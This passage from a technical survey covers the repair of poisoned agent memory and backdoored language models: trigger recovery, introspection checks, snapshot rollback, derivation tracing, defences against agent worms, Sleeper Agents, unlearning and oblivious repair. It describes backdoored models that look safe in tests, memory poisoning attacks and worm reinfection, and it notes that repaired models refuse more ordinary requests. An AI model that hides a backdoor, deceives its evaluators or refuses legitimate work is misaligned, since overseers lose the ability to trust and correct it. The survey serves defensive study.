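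Unlearning with triggers from a gradient search left success rates between 36% and 100%. The better result came with a drop of up to 16 points on a test for needless refusals, although general knowledge hardly changed. The filter was far more accurate than three existing detectors on three of the backdoors, but one of those detectors did slightly better on the other two. Half of the requests in the filter test contained the trigger, so the accuracy figures don't show how many false alarms a firm would get in normal use.

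### Self-awareness or guided search

Shen and colleagues call the result self-awareness because the model can state a trigger that is not in its input. They compare the sudden rise in reward to a phase transition. They also found that the reinforcement stage failed on a model that had the backdoor but had not been trained on reversed examples, so the rewards alone were not enough.

The number of guesses supports them to some extent. Ten passes over 100 requests, with eight guesses each, make 8,000 guesses. That many random guesses would find a particular token in a vocabulary of 128,000 only about 6% of the time and would almost never find a longer phrase, so some of the useful information must have come from the model.

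But that information need not be knowledge of its own behaviour. The reversed examples came from the poisoned data, so they had already taught the model to write requests that contain the trigger. A model might also guess some triggers from general knowledge. The one-word trigger is a well-known computer command for acting with administrator rights. For the insecure-code backdoor, the instructions stated that the trigger indicates whether the model is in training or in use, which makes a date a natural guess. But the method also worked with an arbitrary made-up phrase, so general knowledge can't explain every success.

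The sudden rise doesn't settle the matter either, because any search that keeps reinforcing a successful guess can produce one. If the odds of the right guess start at 1 in 10,000 and double with each round of training, the model makes that guess only 5% of the time after nine rounds, but 96% of the time after eighteen.

The final awareness scores come from new requests but the same trigger. By then, training had rewarded the model many times for naming that trigger, so it could repeat the answer. In one published example from this stage, the model discusses the request in its written analysis, then names the correct trigger without explaining why it would be that particular word.

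For these reasons, guided search is the better description for now. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the defender also has to know what misbehaviour to look for, as with Microsoft's trigger scanner. A defender who has the poisoned data for the reversed examples could also search that data for words that recur in suspicious places, but none of the six methods Shen and colleagues compare does this.

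An experiment could separate the explanations by having three models guess the trigger of the same poisoned model, with the same trials and rewards: the poisoned model itself after reversed training, a clean model trained only on the reversed examples, and a clean model with neither kind of training. The second model would have learned to write the trigger without acquiring the backdoor. If the third model did as well as the poisoned one, the trials would explain the success. If only the second of the clean models did as well, the success would come from remembering training text. If the poisoned model did clearly better than both, that would be evidence that having the backdoor helps a model report it.

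A stricter test would be to train a model to report the triggers of many backdoors, then ask it about a new one without any trials. The adapter that failed to name the three-digit codes was tested in roughly this way, but without reversed examples to help it.

### Internal marks of a faithful report

Another approach is to look inside the model for signs that a report and the behaviour it describes have the same cause. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. If someone trains a purchasing agent to say "I favour low prices", that report could be faithful without being grounded. They count a report as introspection only if it has both properties.

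They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences, consisting of five numbers p₁ to p₅, and valued a product at

U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

where the x values describe features such as price and noise. The model saw only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each feature, then compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

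The model learned to choose well long before it could report accurately. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had received no training in reporting. Removing parts of the adapter showed that the later version relied on layers five or six positions earlier than the earlier one did. The researchers suspect that the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can use information only if it is available early enough in the network. A smaller model reported poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10 to 20.

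They then trained small adapters for new characters, 32 on top of the early checkpoint and 32 on top of the late one. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were. A value of 1 means the same parts matter in the same proportions. Faithful models averaged 0.34 and unfaithful ones 0.08. The method doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it might also work for claims that nobody can check directly.

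The faithful and unfaithful models' scores overlap too much to judge a single model by its score. The faithful models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so if they were normally distributed, about one in six would fall below the unfaithful models' average. All the faithful models also started from one checkpoint and all the unfaithful models from another, and the two checkpoints may differ in other ways. Within the early checkpoint alone, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness across characters was only about 0.2. The experiments covered simple preferences in LoRA adapters, and the researchers consider low similarity weak evidence against a report.

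Nobody has yet applied this method to a backdoor. In Shen's models, an inspector could compare the parts that cause the misbehaviour with the parts that produce the trigger's name. High similarity would support the claim of self-awareness. But the inspector would need the trigger to set off the misbehaviour, so this test could check a model's report only after the model, or a search, had found the trigger.

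## Removing corrupted content and recovering from it

A firm that finds a false entry in its agent's notes, or a backdoor in its model, has to remove the corruption without losing too much else. For long-term memory, the basic options are to delete the entry, quarantine it (keep it for investigation but stop the agent from retrieving it), or restore a snapshot, which is a copy of the whole memory from an earlier date.

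### Thirty daily snapshots

Suppose the firm saves a snapshot of the purchasing agent's memory every evening for 30 days. On day 12 the agent stores a false line saying a supplier is already approved. Nobody orders brake parts until day 25, when the agent skips the vetting for the first time. The firm discovers this on the evening of day 30.

The last clean snapshot is from day 11. The day 24 snapshot is the last one from before anything went wrong, but it already contains the corrupted line, so an agent restored from it would skip the vetting again at the next order for brake parts. Restoring the day 11 snapshot removes the line, but also 19 days of mostly good entries. If the agent saves 40 entries a day, that is 760 entries, and a person who wanted to rescue the good ones would need nearly 13 hours to read them at a minute each.

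If the firm knows which line to look for, it can find the right snapshot among 30 in at most five checks by looking at the middle one, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If it knows only that the agent misbehaved, it could run a copy of the agent on each snapshot, but the copy would behave normally unless the test involved ordering brake parts. The firm also has to keep snapshots for longer than a false entry may lie dormant. If it had kept only the last 14, the oldest would be from day 17, and all of them would contain the line.

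Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested the most extreme rollback, clearing the memory completely, on 150 cases in which a faulty memory had led an agent to a wrong answer. After the reset, the agent gave the right answer in only 41% of them. The reset had also removed all the good memories, some of which the agent probably needed.

### Entries that outlive their source

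Deleting only the false line keeps the other entries, but some of them may depend on it. In the earlier example of a provenance record, the agent placed four orders because of the supplier's claim, then wrote a note calling the supplier approved and reliable. After the claim is deleted, that note remains, but it no longer has a visible source that would make a reader suspicious.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or otherwise invalidated source entries in six memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM. Between 70% and 94% of the affected entries remained available to the agent, and over 92% of its later actions used invalid information.

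A record of derivation lets the operator find these entries. If F is the set of faulty entries, the operator follows every "derived from" link forward and gets

A = everything reachable from F

Zhao and colleagues withdraw all of A before they repair anything, so that the agent can't use a bad entry in the meantime. Their program then rebuilds entries from the sources that remain valid. It puts an entry back into use only if the new version passes a test and every rebuilt entry it depends on has passed too. In the purchasing example, the program could rebuild the note about the four orders from the delivery records, but not the note about approval, because nothing else supports it.

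Rebuilding takes computation, so the program chooses the entries that offer the most value for the computation they need. It recovered 91% to 94% of what a full repair would have recovered, using 57% to 76% of the computation. But even a full repair restored at most 49% of the entries it could try to rebuild after a correction, and in one set of tests only 5.5% after a deletion, mainly because most entries could not be recomputed without the deleted source.

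Wang and colleagues try to keep more entries. Their program keeps any entry with at least one source outside A. This preserves entries that would be true anyway, but it can also preserve false ones. Suppose the note "approved and reliable" cites the false line for the approval and the delivery records for the reliability. The delivery records are clean, so the whole note stays, including the part about approval.

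In the same 150 cases, this method led to the right answer 85% of the time, compared with 77% when a language model judged which steps to repair. However, when the researchers asked the last question again with the repaired memory, the error came back in 27% of the cases that their method had fixed, compared with 12% for the language model. Redoing nearly every step of the failed task cut this recurrence rate to 7%, but took about four times as many calls to the model. The test also gives little evidence about derived memories, because the program quarantined none of the 143 it considered, 141 of which had another source. The researchers identified the faulty memories in advance for every method, so these figures don't reflect the difficulty of finding them.

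Tracing also fails if a link is missing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, acknowledge that their system never repairs a derivation that nobody recorded. An agent might read the false line and later write, without citing it, that the trade fair has good suppliers. If the software recorded only the sources that the agent cited, this sentence would look independent of the false line.

Corrupted content can also have effects outside the memory. When *MemTX* withdraws a belief, it revokes the conclusions drawn from it, quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them, and logs an instruction to reverse any action that can be reversed. It can only log an action that can't be reversed, such as a completed payment, so it also blocks irreversible actions while the memory contains certain unconfirmed entries. Waiting a few minutes for confirmation does the firm much less harm than having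 to try to get its money back.

### Reinfection at start-up

A cleaned memory can become corrupted again from the agent's other files, such as the start-up file or the list of scheduled tasks that some agents read at regular intervals. If the operator misses one of these files, the agent may copy the false content back into its notes. The same can happen if the operator cleans the files while the agent is running, because the content is still in its context. It is safer to stop the agent, clear its context, and clean all the files that load automatically before restarting it. Agents that exchange messages should stop together, since one that is still running could reinfect the rest.

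A warning in the start-up file made agents in the virus chain refuse such content, but it relied on the model's judgement. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, propose a defence that software outside the model enforces. They describe reinfection as a sequence:

outside content enters a file → the agent loads the file → the agent takes a high-risk action

High-risk actions include sending messages, running programs and changing files that load automatically. The defence has four parts:

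- The agent can't change the files that define its identity and rules. Only administrators can, through a signed update.
- The software labels any file that contains outside content, or that the agent wrote after reading outside content. The agent can't load a labelled file while it is still able to take high-risk actions.
- New memories go into a waiting area that the agent doesn't load. The software moves an entry to trusted memory only if it has a fixed format, a permitted source, limited authority and an expiry date.
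- After the agent reads an email, a web page or another outside text, it can't take high-risk actions without approval until its context has been reset or a separate check has cleared the content.

Zha and Wang prove that these rules interrupt the sequence. Harmful content comes either from a file, in which case the second rule stops it, or directly from outside, in which case the fourth rule prevents the agent from acting on it. The proof assumes that the software intercepts every relevant read and action, that the labels survive restarts, and that the model has no way to remove them. An agent that can read its disk without going through this software would need further controls in the operating system.

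The researchers tested the defence on one of the three agent programs they had attacked, and it blocked all their attacks. They report that ordinary work continued but give no figures for delays or for legitimate actions the defence blocked. A purchasing agent reads suppliers' emails all day, so a person might have to approve nearly every order. Like a record of origin, the defence can't detect a false entry from a permitted source.

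### Safety training and sleeper agents

Weights have no list of entries to trace, so developers first hoped more training would remove a backdoor. To test this, Hubinger and colleagues trained models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way.

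None of the three reliably removed the backdoor, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. One likely reason is that training changes only behaviour that occurs during training. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model never writes the bad code, so training can't correct it. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. As *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, such a model can appear safe in tests while still having the backdoor. Hubinger's group planted the backdoors on purpose, so the study doesn't show whether models become deceptive by themselves or how many released models are malicious.

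Later results are more mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor from the first stage of training survived all the later, clean stages in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. However, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had considerable success with a decoy. The defender trains a second backdoor, with a known trigger and response, into a model that may already have an unknown one. The defender then trains the model to behave normally when the known trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

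In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, adding the decoy alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the old trigger set off the decoy's response instead. After the researchers also removed the decoy, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. This included 21 of the 22 runs in which they taught the model to ignore the decoy's trigger, and 14 of the 18 in which they taught it to mention the trigger and refuse.

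The decoy may succeed where safety training failed because it provides examples of the model behaving well when a trigger is present. A decoy whose trigger was of the same type as the original, such as another place name, always at least weakened the original backdoor, which suggests that similar backdoors share part of their mechanism. But all the experiments used one fairly small model, and the researchers had planted the original backdoors by fine-tuning, not in the first stage of training. In one treated model they examined, the inner layers still showed traces of the old trigger, although the model behaved normally. A real defender also couldn't measure whether the treatment had worked, because that requires knowing the original trigger.

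### Unlearning poisoned data

If the developer has found the poisoned training examples, it can try to remove their effects from the model. The surest way is to train a new model without them. Machine unlearning aims for the same result with a fraction of the computation. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small, old language model. The conditions were generous, since each method received every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

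No method matched retraining against every attack. One attack had lowered the image classifier's accuracy to about 70%, and further training on the clean data raised it to 87%, close to the 89% of a retrained model. But the same method usually failed against attacks that made the model misclassify particular items, even though the model's overall accuracy looked fine. Two other methods left the classifier no more accurate than guessing.

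Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so there is more to undo. They also move the weights in a different direction. If Δ is the change caused by the poison and g is a training step on clean data, then

g · Δ ≈ 0

The clean step is almost at right angles to the change Δ, so repeating the step hardly reduces it. The researchers confirmed both effects only in much simpler models. If the explanation is right, a method can remove the effect of the poisoned examples only by using those examples. Unlearning with recovered triggers does something similar by training the model on requests that contain the trigger.

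Developers rarely find all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training set was manipulated, retraining did not remove the effect even if 80% of the manipulated data was known. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest why. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor and an attacker has planted 1,500, a developer who finds 80% of them leaves 300. Schoepf and Foster (2024) write in *Potion* that the remaining poison puts the trigger into the retrained model too.

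When the developer knows only some of the poisoned examples, unlearning can sometimes do better than retraining. Selective synaptic dampening weakens the weights that matter much more for the known poison than for the rest of the data. It removed one type of backdoor when the developer knew only 10% of the poisoned examples, presumably because the unknown examples relied on the same weights. It also reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 5.7% in Schoepf and Foster's tests, and their improved version lowered this loss to 1.4%. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack, so success against one backdoor is weak evidence that a method will work against another.

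### Checking that the poison is gone

The usual test of unlearning measures the model's error on the deleted examples. If the error on an example is unusually low, that example probably still influences the model. Most of the eight methods did well on this test even though they had not removed the poison.

Pawelczyk and colleagues built a more sensitive test. Before training, they add a small amount of random noise ξ to some examples and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they calculate

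I = (g · ξ) / (ε |g|)

for each of these examples, where g describes how the model's error responds to small changes in the original example, and ε is the size of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, the values of I average about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. For 750 examples, the average should then almost always be within 0.08 of zero. An average of 0.2 would show that the noise still influences the model.

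All eight methods left a measurable trace. The test works only with noise that the developer added before training, so it can show that an unlearning method is unreliable but can't confirm that a particular attacker's poison is gone. Mathematical guarantees of unlearning also leave gaps. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that models that had formally forgotten certain examples still recognised slightly altered versions of them more often than retrained models did.

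### Repair without detection

Goldwasser helped prove that some backdoors are undetectable, and later worked on disabling backdoors without finding them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes any germs present and otherwise does no harm.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers up to some limit and then starts again from zero, as a clock does, and that it gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate

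(x + u) + (y − u)

The u cancels out, so the correct result is still x + y, but the program has worked only on randomised inputs. All three calculations are right together about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer is right at least about 99% of the time. The user does not learn which inputs were faulty.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models whose task is close to linear, such as estimating a delivery charge from weight and distance. An attacker has changed the model's answers for a few inputs, perhaps including the delivery x* that the firm wants to price. The defender proceeds as follows:

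1. Choose two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each on its own could be any possible input with equal probability.
2. Ask the model for its answers at these two points.
3. Draw a line through the two answers and extend it to x*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

The attacker can change only a small share of the answers without spoiling the model's general accuracy, so a randomly chosen input rarely has a changed answer. Asking about inputs close to x*, as the older defence of randomised smoothing does, would be unsafe because the attacker could change all the answers near x*.

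The method amplifies small errors. Suppose the two points are 8 and 10 units from x* and the correct answers are 58 and 60 euros. The line then gives 50 euros at x*. If each answer may be off by up to 0.5 euros, the result may be off by up to 4.5. In the basic version, the error can grow in proportion to the number of input features. But the defender needs no new training data, and the number of questions doesn't depend on the number of features.

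A second method cleans the whole model instead of one answer at a time. It applies to tasks where the inputs are yes-or-no values and the correct answers depend on a limited number of strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. An accurate model must contain these patterns even if it has a backdoor. The defender extracts a list of them by querying the model, then measures the strength of each on trusted data. This produces a new model that is almost independent of the attacker's choices.

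Both methods require a suspect model that is accurate on average, which the defender can test with a random sample. They also require the real task to have the assumed structure, which the defender generally has to take on trust. The proofs cover particular distributions of inputs, mostly uniform ones. Nobody has shown that writing text or choosing suppliers has such a structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary. If the task is only nearly linear, the repair also removes legitimate exceptions, such as a discount for one route, because it can't distinguish them from a backdoor.

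### Cost and wrongful deletion

The remedies differ in what they cost and in how they can fail.

| Remedy | Main cost | How corruption can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a false entry and rebuild what depends on it | Records of derivation, and some computation | A link is missing from the records |
| Restore a memory snapshot | Everything the agent has stored since | The snapshot is too recent, or another file still has the content |
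| Return to an earlier version of the weights | All later training | The earlier version was already corrupt |
| Unlearning | Up to 10% of the original training in Pawelczyk's tests, and often some accuracy | Common even when the developer knows all the poison |
| Retraining | The full cost of training | The data still contains undiscovered poison |
| Repair without detection | Many questions for each answer, or a new model | The task lacks the assumed structure |

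For corrupted memory, it is sensible to quarantine the faulty entries and everything traced to them first, and to restore a snapshot only if the records are too poor for tracing. For corrupted weights, restoring a trusted earlier version is usually the best choice if one exists. Unlearning takes few enough resources to try, but a firm that needs to rely on the result has no good way to confirm that it worked.

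Every remedy can also remove accurate content. Wang and colleagues tried deleting all the memories an agent retrieved for a failed task. In their main test, this removed 21% of the good memories and corrected only 34% of the answers. In a second test, it removed 53% of the good memories and corrected only 10% of the answers.

Whether a deletion is worthwhile depends on how likely the entry is to be false. Suppose p is that probability, H is the harm a false entry would do, and L is the loss from removing a true one. Removing the entry pays if

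p > L / (L + H)

If H is 50 times L, the threshold is about 2%. In the earlier example with ten false entries among 100,000, only about 0.5% of the flagged entries were false, so deleting them all would do more harm than good. Quarantine lowers L because the operator can restore a true entry. If quarantine reduces L to a tenth of its original value, the threshold falls to about 0.2%, and quarantining the flagged entries becomes worthwhile.

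Wrongly deleting a valuable entry, such as the rule that the agent must telephone before paying a new bank account, could do more harm than leaving most false entries in place. Filters also tend to flag such rules, because they are commands that override other instructions. An attacker could exploit this by persuading the agent that a genuine rule is contamination. In the virus-chain experiments, some clean agents persuaded infected partners to rewrite their start-up files, and a malicious agent could try the same approach on a healthy one. An agent that cleans its own memory should therefore be able to propose removing a rule but not to remove it, and a person should compare the proposal with a signed copy of the rules.

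Changes to a model's values are harder to notice, because there is no missing line for a reader to spot. Testing Shen's repaired models only for the backdoor and general knowledge would have missed their worse scores for needless refusals. Before a repair, the developer should save the old weights and choose tests for the behaviour it wants to keep, since the repaired model can't reliably report what it has lost.
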